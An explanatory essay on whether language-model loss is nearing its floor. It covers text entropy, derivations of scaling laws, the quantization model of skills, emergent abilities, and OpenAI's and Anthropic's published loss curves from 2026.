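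Later versions of the hypothesis separate the slow fall in entropy per token from the limit it approaches. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) gives the entropy of a passage of n tokens as hn plus a term that grows like a power of n. The constant h is the entropy per token that remains with unlimited context, and it may be positive. Estimates from compressing texts of up to billions of tokens give an exponent of about 0.8 instead of Hilberg's 0.5, with little variation between languages. *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) notes that most researchers suppose that h is positive, although there are mathematical examples of sources for which it is zero.

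Language models can play Shannon's game with far more context than people can. Scheibner and colleagues measured the average number of bits per character that four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, needed to predict web pages. Three of the models had almost identical losses beyond 1,000 characters of context, and their losses were still falling at about 10,000, with no sign of a plateau. The losses fell much more slowly than the earlier data had suggested. Poems were harder to predict, and the loss on them seemed to reach a plateau.

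If each character depended only on the previous 1,000, a good predictor would gain nothing from earlier ones, so the continuing fall points to dependencies over thousands of characters. These may come from the text's subject and style, which become clearer as a reader sees more of it, rather than from links between particular distant words. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) similarly attributes the slow fall to remaining uncertainty about the effective grammar that generates the text.

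These measurements cannot show whether h is zero. A model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, and a curve that is still falling at 10,000 characters may level off at 100,000. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) add in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that the models were trained on other collections of text, so their losses need not converge to the entropy of the test texts.

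### Why the loss falls as a power of the data

The Chinchilla formula describes how fast the loss falls with more text but gives no reason for it. Cagnetta and colleagues derive the rate from two properties of the text itself. The first is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls with context. Writing H_n for the entropy of the next token given the previous n, they assume that

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^−γ

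They also assume that the statistical correlation between two tokens n positions apart weakens as n^−β.

A model has to learn these correlations from a finite sample. In P tokens of training text, chance produces spurious correlations of size about 1/√P, which hide any real ones that are weaker. Real correlations stand out only up to the distance at which n^−β equals P^−1/2. Solving for n gives the longest stretch of past text that the model can use:

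n* ∝ P^(1/2β)

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that stretch, its loss is close to the entropy at context length n*. Substituting n* into the formula for H_n gives

L(P) − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/2β)

On this account more data lowers the loss mainly because the model can use text from further back.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the theory by training small models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles:

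| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, fall of entropy with context | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β, fall of correlation with distance | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/2β | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Usable context after ten times more text | 3.7 times longer | 3.4 times longer |
| Text needed to halve the reducible loss | 42 times more | 136 times more |

The last two rows follow from the exponents. The measured losses fell at rates consistent with the predictions. The team also plotted the loss for each context length, and the curves coincided after rescaling by the two measured exponents, as the theory requires. They checked the assumption of quick learning for contexts of up to 12 tokens, and the loss from poor use of available context shrank faster than the overall loss, as assumed.

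The tests cover only short distances. The usable context reached a few tokens in some runs and a few tens at most, and on WikiText the correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens. Current models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. The entropies came from trained models' losses because there is no practical way to calculate them directly by counting, though different architectures gave nearly the same γ. The theory predicts the rate of approach to H_∞ but not its value.

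It does show how the floor would depend on a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Training loss averages over all positions in the window, so the lowest possible loss for a window of T tokens is the average of H_1 to H_T. Under the assumed power law, this exceeds H_∞ by an amount proportional to T^−γ. A window ten times longer would remove 46% of that excess if WikiText's γ still held at such distances. A developer can lower the irreducible loss by lengthening the window, without changing the text or the objective.

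Dębowski derives the power law from rare facts, starting from Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and many are rare. An artificial source called a Santa Fe process illustrates the argument. Each of its tokens names a fact and states whether it is true. There are infinitely many facts, their frequencies follow Zipf's law, and their truth values never change. A reader can't predict a fact's truth value the first time it appears but can predict it perfectly after that. As the amount of text grows, a smaller share of tokens concern facts the reader hasn't seen, so the loss falls as a power of the amount of text.

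In this process, unknown facts never add more than one bit per token of reducible loss, yet there are always more facts to learn. A fixed distribution can therefore contain an unlimited number of things to learn even when average loss can fall only a little further, though each new fact comes up less often than the last.

This theory predicts a data exponent of 0.2, given the measured power of 0.8 for the growth of entropy, whereas the 2020 scaling law had about 0.095 and the two Chinchilla fits have 0.285 and 0.366. Dębowski doubts that theory alone can explain such varied values. The text may not be the whole explanation, since Liu traces parts of the power law to the model in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*. A network has to represent many more features than its layers have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and the loss from this interference falls in inverse proportion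 to layer width.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, estimate how much a model learns in total. They use "epiplexity" for the structural information that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. For data that follow the Chinchilla formula, and with unlimited compute, the estimate for D tokens is

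S = b/(1 − b) · B · D^(1−b)

With the replication's constants, a trillion tokens would contain about 9 gigabytes of learnable structure, and ten trillion would contain about 38. Each further token adds less structure, but the total has no upper limit as long as there is new text. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not how useful it is for any particular task.

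### Missing computation

A text can also be hard to predict when the context fully determines it. The digits that follow "the product of these two 200-digit primes is" have zero entropy because the primes determine them, but a predictor has to do the multiplication. If the product comes first, it still determines the factors (apart from their order), but they are far harder to find. Majumdar's ceiling is 1 in such cases, however much computation the answer takes.

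Finzi and colleagues therefore define entropy relative to a time limit. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit, and choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The chosen program's length is the epiplexity, and the number of bits it needs to encode the data is the time-bounded entropy.

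A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence, which can have far more time-bounded entropy than ordinary entropy. A million bits generated from a 128-bit seed have at most 128 bits of ordinary entropy. But if the generator is cryptographically secure, no feasible program without the seed can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing, so the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. The proof depends on the standard conjecture that secure generators exist.

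The team also trained language models on cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets every cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Given a random row of 64 cells, the models had to predict the row 48 steps later. The starting row determines the answer, so the true irreducible loss was zero under every rule. Under rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, the models soon predicted perfectly. Under rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder, the loss kept falling slowly as compute grew. Under rule 30, the models made no progress. A scaling law fitted to the rule 30 runs would have put the irreducible loss near the level of random guessing.

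Real and apparent unpredictability can also occur together. In another experiment with rule 30, the researchers ran 4 steps on 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the model. With h cells hidden, the loss settled at h bits, the amount of information missing. But the compute needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, apparently because the model had to consider all 2^h possible starting rows. Stopping earlier would have made the irreducible loss look larger than it was.

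In a scaling law for ordinary text, E may include apparent unpredictability of this kind. Web pages contain results of calculations, outputs of programs and conclusions of arguments, often without the steps that led to them. If none of the models in the fit could work these out, the fit counts the resulting loss as irreducible. Nobody knows what share of E this makes up, but it could be small, since most tokens in ordinary text are not the results of long calculations.

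More computation per answer can remove such a barrier suddenly. Finzi and colleagues compared two ways of predicting rule 54, either predicting the final row directly or writing out the intermediate rows first, much as a reasoning model writes a chain of thought. At low compute, the direct method did better, and it improved gradually by picking up patterns in how the rows develop. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step method suddenly overtook it, probably because the model had learned the simple rule and could apply it repeatedly. The total description length, which counts both the program and the remaining errors, dropped abruptly at that point. A curve fitted only to runs below the threshold would not have predicted the drop.

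## How a small fall in loss can bring a new capability

A model's loss is an average over all tokens, and only a tiny share of them depend on any one skill. Suppose a model learns a skill it needs for one token in a million, such as a step in a certain kind of proof, and its loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0. Its average loss falls by 0.000005. Under the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues use, increasing training compute from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP lowers the average loss by 0.05, which could come from learning 10,000 such skills. On a chart of the loss, learning all of them would look like a slight further decline.

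*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of openly available models of different sizes. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but they added little to the average, which came mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. Some of these badly predicted tokens may be impossible to predict well. The average also counts every token equally, however useful the skill needed to predict it. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) finds that models with the same loss on held-out text can perform differently on particular tasks, and proposes giving more weight to the tokens that matter for each task.

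Average loss can hide the learning of a skill even when a model is trained on a narrow subject. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), a model learned to add numbers, and its average loss levelled off after about 1,000 training steps. Grouping tokens by their loss curves revealed no sudden learning after that point. The researchers then split the changes in loss by the direction in which the model's parameters were moving, and found sudden improvements in skills such as carrying a digit.

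### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues built a theory of scaling on this idea. They assume that predicting text takes a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given skill or lacks it. A well-trained model learns the most frequently used skills first, because they lower the average loss the most. The frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th skill on the list helps to predict a share of tokens equal to

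p_k = k^−(a+1) / ζ(a+1)

where ζ(a+1) is the sum of k^−(a+1) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on its tokens by a fixed amount Δ. A model with the first n skills has only the loss from the missing ones left to remove:

L_n − L_∞ = Δ · Σ p_k (over all k > n) ≈ Δ / (a · ζ(a+1)) · n^−a

The reducible loss therefore falls as n^−a. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the loss falls as a power of model size with the same exponent a. Both Chinchilla fits put that exponent at about 0.34. Halving the reducible loss then multiplies the number of skills by 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7. The formulas give these values for a = 0.34:

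| Reducible loss still left | Skills learned | Rarest of them helps with one token in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 15,000 |
| 5% | 3,900 | 230,000 |
| 2.5% | 30,000 | 3.5 million |
| 1.25% | 230,000 | 54 million |

The last halving in the table lowers the loss by only an eighth as much as going from 10% to zero would, yet it brings about 200,000 new skills. A hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the reducible loss, so in this theory it would multiply a model's skills by about eight, however close the loss already was to its limit. The new skills are also about 15 times rarer in the training text than the previous ones. Rare skills may be less valuable on average, but frequency in text is a poor guide to value. For example, knowing how to design a drug is valuable, even though few tokens on the web depend on it.

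The derivation assumes that the list is endless. If it stops after K skills instead, the sum ends at K and the remaining loss is proportional to n^−a − K^−a, which is the same curve as before moved down by a constant. A researcher who fitted a scaling law to it would find the same exponent and slightly underestimate the irreducible loss, because the fit would absorb the constant. If the list ended at 30,000 skills, for example, the fitted curve would still show about 2.5% of the reducible loss left after the model had learned all of them. So a smooth scaling law cannot show whether the list is about to end.

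A shortage of training text can also limit how many skills a model learns. Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs to see a skill used some minimum number of times to learn it, so a collection of text with too few examples limits n, even if the list of skills is endless. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to this case, assuming that repeating the same text adds no new rare skills.

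### Evidence for and against separate skills

The theory works on an artificial problem designed to fit it. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. Each input specified a subtask and contained 100 random bits, and the network had to decide whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks. The average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly as a power law.

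Real text gave the theory weaker support. Loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it improved across several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on several skills, but a model that learned everything gradually, with no separate skills, would produce the same pattern. Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also trained only one model of each size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise.

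They then tried to identify the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped tokens that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Many groups made sense, such as one containing the next numbers in various numerical sequences. If each group is a skill, group size should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −(a+1). Pythia's loss fell with model size with an exponent a of 0.083, so the expected exponent for group size was −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, which agrees with the theory within their estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more.

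But it would fit almost any version of the theory. A range of 0.2 either side of −1.24 allows values of a from 0.04 to 0.44, so halving the reducible loss could multiply the number of skills by as little as 5 or as much as 30 million. Even the values 0.083 and 0.34 are hard to reconcile, although they describe slightly different quantities (0.083 is for the whole loss and 0.34 for only the reducible part). The factor of 7.7 therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate of how many skills a real model gains.

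The theory's prediction about data also looks wrong. If a skill needs a minimum number of examples, loss should fall as the amount of text grows, with exponent a/(a+1), or about 0.25 when a is 0.34. That is always smaller than a, the exponent for model size. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, however, the exponent for data is slightly larger, at 0.366 against 0.348. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The paper's own "Domino" model, also based on separate skills, predicts equal exponents, which fits published results better.

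Another objection is that Michaud and colleagues treat each skill as a separate contribution to the loss, although they acknowledge that skills may depend on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the theory for leaving out how skills build on simpler ones. If skills do build on one another, learning one rare skill could allow a model to learn many others, and frequency alone would not determine the order in which it learns them. A smooth power law also does not show that the skills exist. Cagnetta and colleagues point to experiments in which loss followed a power law even though the training data, such as random walks on a network, had no explicit power-law structure.

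### Small gains over many steps

A fall in loss can matter even if the model learns no new skill, because many tasks take a long series of steps and one mistake can spoil the result. As in "Meek Models", a success rate of p on each of H independent steps gives p^H for the whole task. The length that a model completes with probability s is therefore

H = ln s / ln p

Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the length of task that the model completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138. On a test of single steps, the score rises only from 99% to 99.5%.

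| Error rate per step | Length completed 50% of the time | Length completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 |
| 1% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. They show that ever smaller gains in accuracy per step are enough to keep METR's time horizon doubling every seven months.

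The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that a model never corrects a mistake. To see what happens in practice, the team designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The team tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without intermediate reasoning.

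All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. The formula gives an average success rate of at most 95.5% per turn, so the models got worse as they went on. Larger models kept going for significantly more turns, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink. The team did not try to fit a scaling law because each family had at most four sizes.

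Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Models with more than 200 billion parameters performed well with a long error-free record, but still got worse when the record contained many errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from next-token prediction itself, because a record full of mistakes makes another mistake a likely continuation. If so, lower loss might not fix the problem and could make it worse. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their developers had trained them to reason this way with reinforcement learning, so the fix came from outside pretraining.

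Reasoning also greatly increased the number of words a model could process in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 could process no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, processed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. Their accuracy per step differed by less than 0.05 percentage points, but GPT-5 could handle a task five times as long. These are models from 2025, and adding up numbers is far simpler than real work. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks.

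By a rough calculation, falling loss would explain only about a third of the growth in task length, measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that errors per step are proportional to reducible loss. With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, as in "Meek Models", reducible loss falls by about a third each year, so task length would grow by a factor of 1.5. Task length has been doubling every seven months, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. The rest of the growth would have to come from other sources, such as reasoning or the ability to notice and repair mistakes. Proportionality is a crude assumption, since a step may depend on a few rare tokens whose loss falls much faster or slower than the average.

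### The dispute over sudden abilities, 2022 to 2024

Researchers first debated the link between loss and capability because some abilities seemed to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers below 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and adding four- and five-digit numbers took more than ten times as much compute.

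In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or its training objective, next-token prediction, might be at fault. Chinchilla also failed, at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. But Google's PaLM, with the same kind of architecture and objective, scored above chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. More scale was enough, although PaLM's training text also differed from GPT-3's.

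Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way researchers scored the answers created the jumps. If a model's chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right rises smoothly from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. On a small test, 3% can easily look like zero, so the ability seems to appear suddenly.

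Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on the scoring method by scoring the same answers from four GPT-3 models in two ways. Performance jumped with model size when they counted only fully correct answers, but improved gradually when they counted wrong tokens. With more test questions, even the small models got whole answers right slightly more often than chance. The researchers also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of those claims relied on one of two scores, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

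Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on the correct answer improved in small models while accuracy stayed flat. They had also argued that this did not explain why accuracy jumped when it did, and that jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. A later review, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds that jumps remain on tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation from the phonetic alphabet. It also objects that the measure Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence on BIG-Bench would not have counted scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size as emergence.

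The dispute about the jumps matters little for the question of saturation. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some abilities are more predictable than they look, but by their account a smooth fall in loss still turns a model that almost never adds correctly into one that usually does. An accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, from scratch on one fixed mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss performed equally well, whether they had reached it through more parameters or more text. On eight of the sets, including reading comprehension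 and general knowledge, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, all examinations or mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

The threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer instead of its accuracy on the examinations. They also tried the Brier score, a measure of squared error that Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended. It improved before the threshold, but only to the score a model would get by giving all four options the same probability. The models had learned to be less confident in their guesses without learning anything about the answers.

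This supports the idea that a small fall in loss can matter a great deal if it crosses a threshold. It doesn't show that more thresholds lie ahead, and Du and colleagues say they cannot guarantee this. The value of 2.2 applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens. Two models trained on different text may have the same loss but different abilities. Loss is a much better guide to ability when the distribution is fixed, as the saturation argument assumes.

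### Chance and mechanism: work since 2025

More recent work confirms that loss alone is a poor predictor of performance on many tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) lists 28 tasks on which performance was not a simple function of loss. As loss fell, performance jumped on some of these tasks, while on others it fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse.

Chance may explain some of these irregularities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of various sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting parameters and other random choices in training. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs mostly succeeded and others mostly failed, with few in between. The share of successful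 runs rose gradually with model size, but anyone who trained only one model of each size would probably have seen a sudden jump in performance.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring method had not created them. The split also appeared in a language model with 500 million parameters. The researchers reset part of the model, trained it further on news text with 10% examination questions, and repeated this with 80 random seeds. Some runs learned to answer in the required multiple-choice format and others never did, while a model three times as large learned it every time. There was also a real minimum size in the addition task, where single-layer networks never handled the longer numbers, however wide they were.

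In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They studied ten training runs for each size, using copies of the models saved at different points in training. On a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, all the runs with 160 million parameters or more succeeded, but some smaller ones never did. In the successful runs, the probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time and then jumped. The jump came at a different time in each run, and earlier on average in larger models.

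Each jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it uses for each prediction. The researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from a version of the model saved just after the jump into one saved just before it. This gave the earlier version most of the ability it lacked, which is good evidence that the lack of the right attention patterns had held it back. The result supports the assumption that models learn some skills in discrete steps, though only for simple skills in small models.

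In an artificial task, Baherwani and colleagues trained networks to compute each output bit from three of 16 input bits. The networks made no progress for long periods and then learned one output bit at a time. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the correct bits, the networks learned the task almost at once. A network without attention learned the correct pattern about ten times better. The training data contained everything needed from the start, so a model can lack an ability that it could still learn with more training. A better architecture may also allow it to learn the ability without any change in the text or the objective.

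### Which ceilings move

Zhang and colleagues provide the broadest recent evidence on what models can achieve with a given amount of pretraining. For each amount, they estimated the benchmark score that only the top 2% of models exceed. To test whether this boundary was stable over time, they fitted it to models from one period and checked what share of the next period's models stayed below it. On four of six benchmarks, that share was within two percentage points of the expected 98%.

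| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Some drift |
| BBH | Varied difficult tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult mathematics | 53.9% | Rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 42.4% | Stable |

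The team then tested another 2,400 models, released up to March 2026. The old boundaries still held for the best of them, with the main exceptions in mathematics. Leaked test questions could have raised the mathematics scores, so the researchers looked for signs of leaks in leading models' scores on a 2025 mathematics competition. They found no clear evidence of leaks but could not rule out a small effect.

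Small models caught up much more in mathematics than in knowledge. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Small models can still take a lot of compute to train. One of this size trained on 30 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The mathematics boundary rose mainly among models trained with high compute.

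The quantization model suggests one explanation. Academic knowledge consists of very many separate facts. Each takes up room in the model and appears rarely in text, so a higher score requires a larger model and more pretraining. Competition mathematics relies on fewer skills, but a model must combine them correctly over many steps. Once a model has learned the skills in pretraining, later training can reduce its errors in using them. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the gap between base models and the boundary was small for knowledge and large for mathematics.

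Pretraining can still be helping when the boundary at fixed compute is stable. On MMLU-Pro, larger models kept a clear advantage even in the latest period, so more pretraining was still the main way to get a higher score. The boundary eventually levels off, as it must on any test with a maximum score. Like the S-curve in "Meek Models", it cannot show what a model might learn that the test does not cover.

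## What the laboratories' own loss measurements show

Most of the loss measurements described so far come from small or openly available models, because the companies with the largest models rarely disclosed their measurements. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models in a post by Pachocki. He acknowledges that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic followed on 4 December with a curve for its Claude models. The two curves show whether frontier pretraining has levelled off in practice, although neither laboratory kept its training text or methods fixed.

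### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured all the losses on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Private code has an advantage over public text because models train on so much of the web that they may already have seen a public test or something close to it. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, GPT-4.5's developers relied on internal sources such as the company's code repository and deliberately kept them out of the training text.

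Pachocki's post gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese article on Anthropic's reply, lists four more models. The last two columns below convert each loss L into a perplexity and into e^−L, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

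| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 | 41.6% |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 2.46 | 40.6% |
| Model with major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 46.8% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 49.7% to 50.7% |

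A model at 0.76 could compress this code into about 16% less space than GPT-4 could, if both divided it into the same tokens. Pachocki writes that a model at about that level began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. But OpenAI's finished models also go through reinforcement learning and reason before they answer, so we can't tell how much the lower loss contributed to those results. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

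The expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from past models. Mowshowitz quotes AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

According to Larsen and colleagues' summary, Pachocki names three drawbacks of using loss as a measure, besides the unknown floor. Losses are hard to compare between laboratories, they leave out advances made after pretraining, and a given loss does not correspond to any test that people could use to decide what to do about the model. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could solve the first problem by assembling one test set for all the companies.

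Pachocki wants laboratories to agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would miss gains from reinforcement learning, that companies could manipulate the loss figure, and that they might shift their efforts to reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, although Ivanov estimates from open-weight models that it would at most halve the speed of progress.

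### Flat years, then a bend

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted OpenAI's losses by release date and fitted a line with one bend. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the newest model, which OpenAI has not released. According to Techkoll's Swedish article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since put the speedup at 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend. A wide range is to be expected, because the fit estimates a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend from about a dozen points.

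The earlier progress was also less steady than the figure of 0.022 a year suggests. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, a drop that would take three and a half years at that rate. After GPT-4, the loss hardly moved until GPT-5.3, when it began to fall again. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Mowshowitz finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

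Later models reached losses far below 0.90, so the plateau near that level was not the irreducible loss. With only the data up to 2025, it would have looked like saturation, because losses of 0.99, 0.91, 0.904 and 0.902 fit a curve that levels off at about 0.90. GPT-4.5 had already reached 0.876 in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released o3 with a loss of 0.902.

Loss can stay flat across a series of releases for reasons unrelated to the limits of prediction. A company may release a small, cheap model after a large one, or build several products on the same base model. The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by only about 0.002, as we would expect if they shared the same base model or nearly the same one. If so, these three points on the flat stretch should count as one.

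Release dates may distort the slope too. If OpenAI had shortened the delay between pretraining and release by four months over the nine months after the bend, thirteen months of pretraining progress would have appeared in nine. That would make the slope 1.4 times as steep, far short of sevenfold.

No scaling law predicts that loss will fall in a straight line over time. If compute grows by the same factor each year and the distribution stays fixed, the loss should fall by a little less every year. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster instead, so either effective compute began to grow much faster or something other than scale changed. If the recent rate continued, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months and to 0.68 in six. At the earlier rate, reaching those levels would take 2.7 and 3.6 years.

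### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's series runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's Chinese-language article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's internal capability index.

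Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their scores on the internal index rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140. Anthropic's loss still fell over the longer period before 2026, while OpenAI's was comparatively flat. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because of their different trends in earlier years.

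The two curves cannot show which laboratory has the better base model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes are comparable. One company's code may be more repetitive and therefore easier to predict. Longer tokens would also raise both a company's loss and the yearly drop in that loss by the same proportion. The ratio between the slopes before and after a bend is safer to compare, because the unit cancels out as long as a company keeps its tokens the same.

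### A constant test and changing training

The two curves can refute one version of the saturation claim, that by 2025 developers had reached the limit of predicting code, whatever they tried. OpenAI's later models predicted the same code much better. The curves can't test the narrower claim about a fixed distribution, because over those years the companies changed their training text, model designs and amount of compute. Neither company published a curve of loss against compute, which is what a scaling law describes. Raschka considers OpenAI's data proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but also asks for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

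Even with the compute figures, the fall in loss would be hard to interpret because the floor is unknown. Suppose the reducible loss on OpenAI's code shrinks with effective compute at the exponent used in "Meek Models", 0.155. That exponent comes from web text, so the results are only illustrative. The table shows how much effective compute would have to grow for the loss to fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, and then to the middle of Pachocki's range.

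| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss at 0.91 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Growth in effective compute, 0.91 to 0.76 | Growth in effective compute, 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 3 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 19 times | 8 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 71 times | 41 times |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 3,200 times | impossible |

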